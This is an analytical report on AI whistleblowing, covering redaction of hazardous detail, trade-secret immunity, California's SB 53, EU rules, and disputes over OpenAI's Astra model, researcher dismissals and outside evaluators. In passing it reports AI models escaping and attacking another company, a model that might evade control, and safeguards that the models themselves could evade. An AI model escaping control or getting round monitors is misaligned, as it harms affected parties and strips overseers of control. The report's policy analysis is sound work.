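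The dispute over the H5N1 bird flu virus tested redaction more directly. H5N1 had killed roughly 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in the United States and Japan separately made versions that could spread between ferrets, which scientists use to study human flu. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* reports that Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, so news of his success was public before anyone could redact the papers.

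The American government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review both papers. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that the board had no legal power over publication. Holtcamp (2012) reports in *One Study, Two Paths* that all 23 members voted in December 2011 to recommend that the journals publish the conclusions but omit key details of how to repeat the experiments. Researchers with a legitimate need would get those details separately, an arrangement close to the division between a public version and a sealed one.

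In February 2012, 22 participants at a World Health Organization meeting read the full and redacted versions of two H5N1 papers under tight security and agreed that redaction was not a viable option for them. The meeting's report, reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), says that knowledgeable scientists could easily work out what was missing because the experiments used familiar methods. It also says there was no practical way to send the details to everyone around the world who needed them and still keep them confidential.

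The board reversed its advice after the researchers revised their papers. According to Holtcamp, it did so because members had come to think the research was less dangerous than it first seemed and had found that redaction wouldn't work. Ken Berns, a board member, said there was no good international system for sharing the details and no agency willing to run one. Nature published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and Science published Fouchier's in June.

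The claim that scientists could fill the gaps was an expert judgement, not an experimental result. Some of the people at the meeting had been directly involved in the research or its possible publication, and everyone there had read the full papers. People who have seen a missing step can't easily judge how obvious it is. A better test would be to give the redacted version to a trusted expert who hasn't seen the original and ask her to reconstruct what was removed. Larkfield's researcher could try this with an outside specialist bound by confidentiality. If the specialist guesses branch replay from the public version, the redaction protects little.

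Sharing hazardous details only with those who need them is easier for most whistleblowers than it was in the H5N1 case. Health laboratories in many countries needed the H5N1 mutations to watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses, but a regulator investigating a skipped test may be the only one who needs the sealed records. Outsiders could still guess what was withheld, particularly when a lab's secret is a known method applied at a larger scale.

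### When the hidden capability is the wrongdoing

The procedure can fail at its first step. Suppose a lab tells the government that its new model can't help anyone make a virus more contagious, although the lab's own tests show that it can. The lab breached its duty to report this ability by hiding it. An employee can't fully explain what the lab concealed without revealing the ability herself.

A whistleblower might say publicly that an AI lab gave the government false results from a biological safety test, without saying what the model can do. A sealed copy of the results would let government scientists repeat the test and check her claim. This keeps the method of getting dangerous help from the model secret, but her statement still suggests that the model can give such help.

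Blurring details helps even less if the allegation is that a lab has built a far more powerful model than it admits, because the allegation alone may cause rivals to speed up. If the concern is about a new technique, as it was with Astra, outside experts may need to know what the technique is before they can judge the danger. Editing the document can't remove the main hazard in these cases, so she has to decide who should hear the allegation and when.

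Telling the regulator before the public matters most when people outside the lab can already use the model. A public statement that names the model would tell criminals which one to try, possibly before the lab has added safeguards or withdrawn it. The employee should first give the regulator the full results, and leave the model's name out of anything public until the lab has restricted access.

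## What the law allows a discloser to reveal, and to whom

Larkfield's researcher has put the full email, the test results and the description of branch replay in a sealed technical annex. Whether she can lawfully share it depends mainly on the recipient.

A discloser needs two kinds of legal protection, and a law may offer one without the other. Immunity stops a lab from winning a lawsuit against her for revealing its secrets. Protection from retaliation lets her challenge the lab if it fires or demotes her for speaking up.

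### The federal immunity for trade secrets

A trade secret is valuable information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret. An unpublished training method such as branch replay would normally qualify. In the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, Congress gave immunity to people who reveal such secrets while reporting a suspected violation of law. The rule is 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), and its official text is in govinfo's *Economic espionage*. It covers two main situations:

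- Someone reveals the secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation.
- Someone includes the secret in a document filed under seal in a lawsuit or other proceeding.

The immunity covers disclosures made in confidence to an official or a lawyer, and a reporter is neither. A disclosure may reach an official "indirectly", so a lawyer could pass the annex on. Telling a reporter about branch replay wouldn't count as indirect disclosure, even if officials read the article, because a published article isn't a disclosure in confidence and is meant to inform the public as well as the authorities.

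Giving the annex to a newspaper isn't automatically a crime, either. Theft of trade secrets carries up to 10 years in prison, but prosecutors have to prove that the accused intended someone other than the owner to benefit economically. An employee who sells code to a rival fits that description much better than one who wants a safety test done. The researcher is more likely to face a civil suit from Larkfield.

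The immunity also has limits when she does go to an official. It applies only to trade secret law, so it wouldn't excuse her for breaking into a restricted folder. It also doesn't mention confidentiality agreements, so a lab might still be able to sue her for breach of contract. Employers have to tell staff and contractors about the immunity in any such agreement. An employer that doesn't can still sue, but it can't recover extra damages or legal fees from the person it failed to tell.

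The most important limit for AI disclosures is that the discloser must suspect a violation of law. A lab that breaks a voluntary promise or builds something dangerous may not have broken any law.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), partly fills this gap. The Act requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These developers have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. A developer that violates its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

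If Larkfield is a large frontier developer and its March policy is part of its framework, skipping the outside test is a suspected violation of law. The researcher can then give the annex to an official in confidence with much less fear of a trade secret claim. The Act also forbids frontier developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so the same reasoning could help an employee whose lab lied about its model's ability to make a virus more contagious.

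SB 53 has its own protection against retaliation, but only for "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A lab can't use a contract to stop them from reporting to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to deal with the problem, and it can't punish them for doing so. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the lab has violated the Act's transparency rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk.

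A risk counts as catastrophic only if the lab's activities threaten to contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also evade control, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition excludes information already available elsewhere in much the same form, so a low counterfactual contribution matters legally as well as ethically.

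The researcher would struggle to show that a break-in at one payroll system was evidence of a billion-dollar risk. She would do better to rely on the missed test, because she can prove a violation without estimating how many people Heron might hurt.

It isn't clear whether she is a covered employee. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (early 2026) suggests that the term probably includes most staff whose work relates to AI safety, but that courts could limit it to part of the safety team. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible. The Act generally doesn't cover contractors.

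Whether SB 53 covers an employee matters especially when she discloses hazardous detail. An employee who isn't covered can still report a violation of SB 53 under California's older whistleblower law. But that law, as reproduced by FindLaw, doesn't apply when an employer acts against someone for breaching the confidentiality of trade secrets. *Who is a “Whistleblower”?*, a California regulator's archived page from before SB 53, includes the same warning.

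The new protection for covered employees has no such exception. On a plain reading, a member of the safety team could send the attorney general the whole annex and remain protected, while a colleague who did the same might not. Courts could still read the two laws differently. An employee who is unsure of her status could send only the version without branch replay and let the attorney general ask Larkfield for the rest, which may protect her job as well as keep the hazardous detail secret.

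SB 53 also lets labs redact the documents they must publish where this is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. As far as those concerns allow, labs must describe what kind of information they removed and why. They must keep the unredacted information for five years. An employee who thinks a redaction hides a violation can tell the attorney general which passage to request.

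### The proposed federal law

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect AI insiders from retaliation nationwide, but it was still a proposal in early December 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced it on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to a committee. In June 2026, LegisLetter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* still listed that referral as the latest action. In August, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) urged Congress to strengthen the proposals before it. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless lawmakers pass it first.

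The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would cover current and former employees and contractors. They could report violations of federal law, failures to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, and security lapses, such as poorly protected weights, that might let someone steal advanced AI. Permitted recipients include regulators, law enforcement agencies, members of Congress and supervisors, but not journalists.

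The bill protects only a "lawful act" of providing information, so it may not protect an employee who gives a regulator a secret technique to show that it is dangerous, if no law forbids the technique. The bill covers reports of some lawful dangers, but the trade secret immunity requires a suspected violation of law. Her employer could argue that revealing the technique was unlawful, so the bill doesn't protect her. Congress could prevent this argument by extending the immunity to every danger the bill covers.

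Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, identified other gaps in the bill. It would not protect researchers at independent organisations that test a lab's models, because they don't work for the lab. It also does not cover public disclosure. Gitau and colleagues want it to protect people who go public after official channels have failed, or when those channels would be futile or the danger is imminent and serious. This protection would not extend to disclosing classified information.

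### The European rules and the "Right to Warn" letter

The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive already protects some public disclosures. People can go public if they have reported a breach to the authorities and nobody took appropriate action in time. They can also go public if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the danger to the public is imminent or manifest, or that going to the authorities would bring retaliation or achieve little.

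A report or public disclosure that meets the Directive's conditions is lawful even if it includes trade secrets. The discloser must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information was necessary to reveal the breach. By that standard, Larkfield's researcher could justify publishing her two dates, but probably not the description of branch replay. Authorities that receive trade secrets may use or disclose them only as far as proper follow-up requires.

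From August 2026, the EU AI Act applies the Whistleblower Directive to reports of violations of the Act. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened a channel for such reports in November 2025 and accepts them anonymously. These rules are much more useful to an employee in Dublin than to one in San Francisco, whose employer could sue her in an American court under American law.

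The signers of the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter wanted AI companies to accept something similar voluntarily. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Sayidali and colleagues recount that one signer, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Such a promise forbids even criticism that reveals no technical information, so it has little to do with preventing hazards.

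In the letter's fourth principle, the signers asked companies not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. They accepted that staff should first use an anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation, once an adequate one exists. Until then, staff should remain free to warn the public, but should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. Under the third principle, on open criticism, trade secrets should have appropriate protection.

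SB 53 provides part of the process the signers wanted. Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal channel and report its use to officers and directors every quarter. But the Act doesn't create a route to an independent expert organisation, so by the letter's standard staff might still be entitled to go public. That standard is only a request to companies and wouldn't help anyone in court. It also doesn't cover cases where the proof of danger is itself a trade secret. The Directive allows the discloser to reveal the secret in such cases if she reasonably believes this is necessary.

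### Export controls and classification

Protection under trade secret law doesn't override export controls. American export rules cover technical information as well as goods, and telling a foreign national about controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States. If the researcher sent her annex to an evaluator in London, she would be exporting it.

Most technical information isn't on the government's control list and needs no licence for most destinations. A general training method like branch replay probably falls into this group, although a lawyer should check. Some hazardous details are on the list, including technology for developing certain hacking tools and producing certain pathogens. The controls on hacking technology contain an exception for reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, which would help the researcher when she warns the supplier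 about its login page. Information that is already public is generally exempt, so a complaint about recurrent depth could cite the academic papers.

The Biden administration introduced a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the control. A whistleblower rarely needs to send anyone the weights, so she can usually avoid the question of whether sending them is legal.

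Classification is stricter, but it covers less of what labs do. Under a 2009 executive order, the government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, or that someone produces for it. A lab's own discovery doesn't become classified just because it is dangerous. The main exception is nuclear weapons data, which the law restricts from the moment it is created. The government invoked that restriction against the magazine The Progressive. Work that a lab does for the government may also be classified, and the security clearances proposed for cryptographic research could bring more lab work under classification.

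An employee can disclose Larkfield's trade secrets to a state attorney general in confidence, but sending classified material to an office without the right clearances could be a crime. An employee with classified material needs a recipient cleared to see it, such as an agency's inspector general.

### One annex, four recipients

Suppose that Larkfield is subject to SB 53, that nothing in the annex is classified or export-controlled, and that the researcher had permission to see all of it. The table shows what happens if she sends the annex to each of four recipients.

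| Recipient | Immunity under federal trade secret law | Protection from retaliation under SB 53 | Who else may see the annex |
|---|---|---|---|
| State attorney general | Yes, if she sends it in confidence solely to report the violation | Yes, if she is a covered employee | Other officials, if the attorney general passes it on |
| Her lawyer | Yes, on the same condition | Not a listed recipient | Normally nobody without her permission |
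| Outside evaluator | Not a listed recipient | Not a listed recipient | Depends on what the evaluator has agreed to |
| Newspaper | No | No | Potentially everyone |

The evaluator may be the best person to judge whether branch replay made Heron dangerous, but disclosing the method to them is legally risky. If Larkfield has already given the evaluator access to the method, the researcher may be allowed to discuss it with them. Otherwise, she could ask her lawyer about hiring the evaluator as a confidential expert, or suggest that the attorney general hire them.

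Evaluators who find a problem themselves also have little protection. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended safe harbours for outside evaluators as well as protection for whistleblowers. SB 53 followed three months later, but LawAI notes that it doesn't protect evaluation providers from retaliation. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, so more people will soon be in this position.

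Removing the annex makes a disclosure to the newspaper less risky but not safe. The public version doesn't describe branch replay, so Larkfield would have a weaker trade secret claim. Larkfield could still claim that quoting the email breaches her confidentiality agreement. SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect any disclosure to the public, even when the danger is imminent.

### Whether recipients can keep and understand secrets

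A covered employee's report to the attorney general is exempt from California's public records law, so a rival can't obtain it with a records request. The attorney general may send it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. These rules reduce the risk of a leak, but each agency that receives the report is another place it could leak from.

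SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to restrict the reports labs submit about internal use of their models to staff with a specific need to know. The Act has no equivalent rule for employees' reports to the attorney general, though these may describe the same models in more detail.

There is little evidence about how well recipients keep technical secrets. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied cases from 1978 to 2020 in 15 industries, sampled at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. Only four of the 30 whistleblowers were known to have sought anonymity, and two of them, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, later lost it. These cases don't show how often a regulator would let a technical annex leak, because all four had given information to journalists or publishers, and a whistleblower's identity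 is a different kind of secret from a training method.

The study is more useful for estimating how many recipients may end up with the annex. Half of the whistleblowers made their first report to someone outside their organisation, but at least 83% made their final report to an outsider. Many people evidently try one recipient, get no result and turn to another. If the researcher attached the annex to every report, each failed attempt would leave another copy. She could instead begin with the public version and provide the annex only when a recipient needs it and has a secure way to receive it.

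Distrust may also push people towards recipients who are less able to protect a secret. In at least 40% of Beri and Baker's cases, the whistleblower had doubted that anyone would act on a report. The share could be as high as 83%, because they couldn't determine this for many of the cases. Their sample contains only people whose disclosures succeeded, so it leaves out anyone who was discouraged enough to stay silent.

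Beri and Baker point to the workload of the whistleblower programme at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, as one reason for such doubts. The programme received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year, and critics say that only 30 to 50 employees sift through them, which is at least 500 tips per employee. An office with this workload might overlook an allegation whose importance depends on a technical annex.

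In AI cases, the office may also not understand the annex. LawAI warns that both the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services need specialised expertise to assess catastrophic risks, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a lab has broken no law. A broken promise about an outside test is easier to handle, because a lawyer can compare the dates without knowing how branch replay works.

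Congress may eventually create a better-qualified recipient. Hashim and colleagues describe three bills that would each set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced AI. The regulator's staff would need to understand techniques like branch replay for this work. Until such an office exists, before sending the annex, the researcher should ask who will read it. If nobody in the attorney general's office can assess the method, she can ask the office to bring in an expert under a confidentiality agreement.

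## When hazard is given as a reason for silence

Suppose Larkfield responds to the researcher's public version by calling it a dangerous leak. The company has a point about the 30% limit, because rivals can learn something about Heron from it, but the two dates show only that the company broke a promise. Readers who haven't seen the email or the test results can't easily check whether either detail is dangerous. A lab can therefore call a disclosure hazardous when its real objection is that the disclosure is embarrassing, and few outsiders could prove it.

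Labs have a motive to cite hazard as a reason for silence. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quotes the "Right to Warn" signers' view that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". Confidentiality also makes critics easier to dismiss, because employees bound by it must stay vague or risk losing their jobs. The signers blamed confidentiality agreements for their silence, and Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that they called OpenAI reckless without offering many details.

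### Who decides what is sensitive

The lab usually makes the first decision about what to withhold, under rules it wrote itself. In the April 2025 version of its safety framework, OpenAI allowed itself to redact or summarise published test results where necessary, for example to protect intellectual property or safety. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic promised to release key information about its evaluations, but not sensitive details. Wording this broad could cover instructions for an attack, a trade secret or an awkward test result. A reader who finds a gap in a published report can't tell which of these the company removed.

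SB 53's rule that large developers must describe their redactions helps, but someone still has to check that the description is honest.

Few companies have committed to that kind of check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Many used phrases like "as appropriate" about important decisions, without making clear who had the final say. Some weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why.

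The study covers risk management in general rather than secrecy in particular, and it assesses what companies wrote down rather than what they do. It doesn't show that labs abuse their discretion, but it suggests that under most of these frameworks, nobody independent would be responsible for questioning a manager's decision to mark an embarrassing document "sensitive".

### What OpenAI chose to announce about Astra

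Labs also reveal capabilities themselves when they see a reason to. On 2 August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra, then unreleased, had solved ten long-standing mathematical problems. It published the proofs and said that each had cost about $2,000 in tokens, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical' hacking capabilities* (2026). Five days later, it said that it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities" in the same model, a conclusion it had reached only the night before.

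Rivals learned from both announcements that something worked, and the source was the most credible one possible. The price was especially informative because it suggested that a model could now do valuable research cheaply. If an anonymous employee had given a reporter the same facts, OpenAI could have accused her of fuelling a race.

The second announcement had a clear safety purpose, since it gave governments and security teams time to prepare. OpenAI also said it would keep Astra off the public web, pause development work outside restricted test environments, and better protect the model's weights. The case for publicising the mathematics is different, because although the proofs were useful to mathematicians and showed the public how fast AI was improving, they also advertised the company's next product.

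SiliconANGLE noted that OpenAI didn't specify which of two ways of reaching the critical level under its framework applied. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or by planning and carrying out attacks on such systems when a user gives it only a general goal. Specifying which applied would have helped defenders a little and attackers hardly at all, since attackers couldn't use Astra. But OpenAI may not have known yet, because it had said only that it couldn't rule the capability out.

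Because OpenAI announced a dangerous capability the day after identifying it, the company can't plausibly argue that the existence of such a capability must always stay secret. It can still object if an employee reveals how the capability works.

### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation. The company confirmed the dismissals and said the three had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. It also said its investigation had found a pattern of misconduct (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*). OpenAI didn't name the researchers or the organisation, or indicate what kind of information had allegedly been shared.

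The three were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to audit the incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

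On 8 October, the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI. They denied telling The Information about Astra's recurrent depth or any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They said abrupt dismissals like theirs were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past" and that current employees were afraid to speak. They urged the company to keep its models' reasoning readable and to honour its promise to let outside auditors work inside the company. They feared OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending METR's work or giving external auditors "much more limited access and scope".

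Each also posted a separate explanation:

- Korbak said OpenAI had told him, verbally but not in writing, that it was firing him because of the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He said the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard walked him out.
- Wang said the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to her, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department never finished the job.
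- Balesni wrote that he believed the company had fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) adds that, according to the letter, he had been working across companies on commitments to keep AI monitorable, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

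OpenAI replied on 9 October. It stood by the dismissals and said its investigation had uncovered "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). It said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns. The company praised the three researchers' contributions, called the outcome deeply sad, and said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. It told Forlini that the three had committed a number of violations of its information policies, but it didn't link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

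Nobody has made public which documents the researchers allegedly mishandled, who received them, or whether they contained anything that a rival or criminal could use. OpenAI called the information sensitive, which isn't the same as hazardous. Wang says the reason she was given was about what she could read, not what she told anyone. The public evidence doesn't show whether the dismissals protected the public from a real danger, enforced an ordinary confidentiality rule, or punished people for safety work.

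Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to talk to an auditor can still send the auditor something he has no permission to share. A company can also have a real rule and enforce it only against people whose work it finds inconvenient. OpenAI's denial is weak evidence, because a company would probably deny retaliation whether or not it had retaliated. Balesni's belief about the company's motive is also weak evidence, since he may be sincere but mistaken.

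The more specific statements are easier to check. If Wang asked the IT department to remove her access, there should be a record of the request. METR and OpenAI should both have copies of Korbak's messages, and an independent reviewer could compare them with what OpenAI had agreed to share. The reviewer could publish a conclusion without publishing the messages. Privacy and the risk of a lawsuit may be good reasons for OpenAI not to discuss former employees in public, but neither would stop it from giving each of them a written explanation, which they could publish if they chose.

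The researchers' fear about audits had some background. On 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) released a letter to OpenAI citing new reporting and research that suggested the company might have limited the independent audit of the Hugging Face attack. Three days later, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access".

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations, including METR, so the researchers' worst fear did not come true. But the access was narrower than Altman had promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. One of the four, Apollo Research, has to involve OpenAI before any substantive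 conversation with an employee the company hasn't pre-approved. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. The company replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. There is no evidence that the dismissals led to these limits. A company worried about its secrets might have wanted them anyway.

### The case for making capabilities public

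Some critics want labs to publish what their best models can do even when no one has broken a rule. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had risked his OpenAI equity by refusing to sign the non-disparagement agreement, argued in an April 2025 essay that training AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical. He expected a company that built AGI to hide it by default for months while using it to speed up its own research. Only a small group of staff and executives, and perhaps a few officials, would know what the system could do.

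Kokotajlo saw two dangers in this. The small group would have to judge whether the system was trustworthy, and most of the world's experts would have no chance to spot its mistakes. If the system turned out to be trustworthy, the same few people would control an extraordinary source of power without the public's knowledge. He therefore wanted companies to tell the public about their most capable internal systems and their reasons for thinking them safe.

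He had once worried that announcing milestones would make rivals race harder. By 2025 he thought that they would race about as hard as they could anyway and that foreign governments would probably find out what was happening even if the American public didn't. He compared this to the Manhattan Project, which hid the atomic bomb from Americans but not from Soviet spies.

Charnock and colleagues turn this general case into a list of what developers should report about models they use in-house. They suggest a report every 90 days, or sooner if the company significantly changes how it uses such models. Their four priorities are:

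- which worrying behaviours the company monitors for, and what it plans to do if it sees them
- how the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones
- which safety measures apply to the internal models
- what share of the changes to its training process a human expert reviews, and how

None of these would give a rival a training method. The first and last would especially help hold a lab to account, because an investigator could later compare what the lab did with what it had said.

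Charnock and colleagues also consider why a lab might object to disclosure. The table separates reasons that involve danger to the public from those that involve only the company's reputation or commercial position.

| Information | Danger if published | Cost to the company | Suggested form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of computing power given to internal models | Rivals may speed up | Reveals its research strategy | A rounded or relative figure, with details for a regulator |
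| Tasks the models do and how independently they work | Little | Reveals working methods and may attract criticism | A public summary, with details for trusted outsiders |
| Safeguards and how well they withstand attack | Attackers or the models themselves could evade them | Weak results look bad | A redacted public account, with full results under seal |
| Internal rules and who can use the models | Little | May expose poor management | A public summary, with confidential review |

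The third row shows why a single document can justify both secrecy and suspicion. Charnock and colleagues say that explaining how a lab trains a model to behave well generally reveals no specific weakness, while describing a particular monitoring system might help someone get around it. Outsiders can still test such systems privately. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic could use his findings to fix the problems without first revealing them to attackers.

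The proposal acknowledges two weaknesses. A lab could understate what its models can do, and outsiders without access would struggle to detect this. A duty to publish could also make a lab less eager to examine its own practices, because it would have to report whatever it found.

### The case for keeping capabilities secret

Kokotajlo's opponents can reply that an official announcement does more than confirm a rumour. Rivals learn roughly when the breakthrough happened and stop doubting it, and their managers can use the news to argue for larger budgets. The announcement may also lead foreign spies to concentrate on one company. Nobody can withdraw it if these fears prove right. Even Charnock and colleagues would share some figures about computing power only with regulators or outsiders bound by confidentiality agreements.

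Secrecy can also let a careful lab slow down. Suppose a lab is six months ahead and its rivals don't know it. The lab could spend four of those months on testing and still come first. If it announces its lead, its rivals may speed up, and the lab may no longer feel able to wait. The strength of this argument depends on how likely the lab is to use its lead for testing.

Keeping some secrets, such as an attack on a cipher that hospitals still use, also protects people who have no connection to the lab. But this part of the reply barely weakens Kokotajlo's argument, because he didn't want the public to have the weights or the recipes. He wanted the public to know that dangerous systems exist and how companies justify them, and the real disagreement is over whether to disclose that.

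### Where the two sides differ

People who agree on how to weigh the risk of fuelling a race between labs against the value of accountability can still disagree about publishing. Suppose a lab has automated most of its own research. To use invented numbers, announcing this would do 100 units of harm if rivals didn't already know, and would prevent 200 units if public pressure made the lab correct its mistakes.

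| | Chance rivals don't know | Expected harm | Chance pressure works | Expected benefit | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter of publicity | 0.2 | 20 | 0.30 | 60 | +40 |
| Supporter of secrecy | 0.8 | 80 | 0.05 | 10 | −70 |

The result would still be negative if the supporter of secrecy changed her mind about only one point. It would rise to −10 if she accepted only that rivals probably know, and it would be −20 if she accepted only that pressure often works.

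How much rivals are likely to know depends on the kind of information. The existence of a powerful unreleased model is hard to keep secret, because staff change jobs, talk to friends and speak to reporters. Anthropic and OpenAI also found cryptographic weaknesses separately, so a breakthrough at one lab may be close at another. Methods seem to stay secret for longer. For example, the attacks behind the NSA's warning had not become public as of early December 2026. This evidence favours Kokotajlo on whether rivals know that a capability exists, and his opponents on whether rivals know how it works.

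The evidence on public pressure is mixed. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that in September, leaders of frontier companies called for "pacing the frontier" and committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access. According to NPR, Altman made his promise after details of the Hugging Face attack had shaken the field. Publicity about a danger therefore seems to have helped produce a real commitment within about two months, but two months later OpenAI's programme fell short of it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) was glad the programme existed at all, since he thought nobody was forcing OpenAI to act, but he didn't think it met Altman's pledge. Outside evaluation may also reveal a problem without slowing a lab down.

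That example involved an accident, and publicity about a success may have a different effect. Rivals have a reason to check their own safeguards when they learn that a lab's models escaped and attacked another company, but mostly a reason to catch up when they learn that its model solved ten famous problems for $2,000 each. People who want public pressure to slow the labs should therefore prefer disclosing incidents, failed tests and broken commitments to disclosing impressive results.

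The third disagreement is over who should classify information. A lab understands the technical danger best but has the most to lose from criticism. A security agency may have its own reasons for secrecy, as Soghoian's complaint about the NSA illustrates. A newspaper benefits from a good story and may not understand what it publishes.

Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI is one attempt to divide this power. The terms Mowshowitz quotes let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo may tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*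 (2026) calls the right to explain the limits of its work publicly an essential part of the agreement.

These terms leave OpenAI in control of many details but make it harder to hide that something is missing. The evaluators still have a conflict of interest because they need OpenAI's permission to do the work. A regulator that could see the unredacted report would be a stronger check if its staff could understand it.

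### Telling a hazard from a pretext

Someone who hears a lab call a disclosure hazardous can ask six questions:

1. Does the lab identify the dangerous detail and explain who could do what with it?
2. Will it let a qualified outsider see that detail under seal?
3. Does it follow the same rule in its own publicity?
4. Does it release the parts that aren't dangerous?
5. Does it say when, or under what conditions, the secrecy can end?
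6. Does it treat flattering and unflattering findings alike?

Larkfield would do well on these questions if it objected only to the description of branch replay, gave the attorney general the full email and confirmed the two dates. It would do badly if it called the whole email hazardous, refused to show it to anyone and threatened to sue the researcher over the first half of the sentence. If it had also boasted in a press release that Heron was the best hacker of any AI model, it could hardly claim that the 30% limit revealed too much.

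The table applies five of the questions to two real cases. It leaves out the sixth because there isn't enough public information to answer it for either.

| Question | Anthropic and OpenAI's cryptographic discoveries | OpenAI's October dismissals |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the detail? | Partly: attacks on existing cryptography, but not which algorithms | No |
| Sealed route? | Yes, they told the government | None publicly known |
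| Same rule for its own publicity? | Broadly: Anthropic published a separate attack that experts judged impractical | Impossible to judge without knowing what the information was |
| Releases the rest? | Mostly, but not the dates of the discoveries | No |
| Says when secrecy can end? | Not for the methods, though both plan to replace their own affected cryptography by mid-2027 | No |

The companies' claim about cryptography looks like a genuine hazard claim with a few unexplained omissions. The second column shows how little there is to assess in OpenAI's case. It doesn't show that OpenAI acted in bad faith, especially since OpenAI never publicly said that the information was dangerous to anyone. The evidence doesn't support citing the dismissals as an example of a lab preventing the spread of hazardous information, or of a lab using hazard as an excuse.

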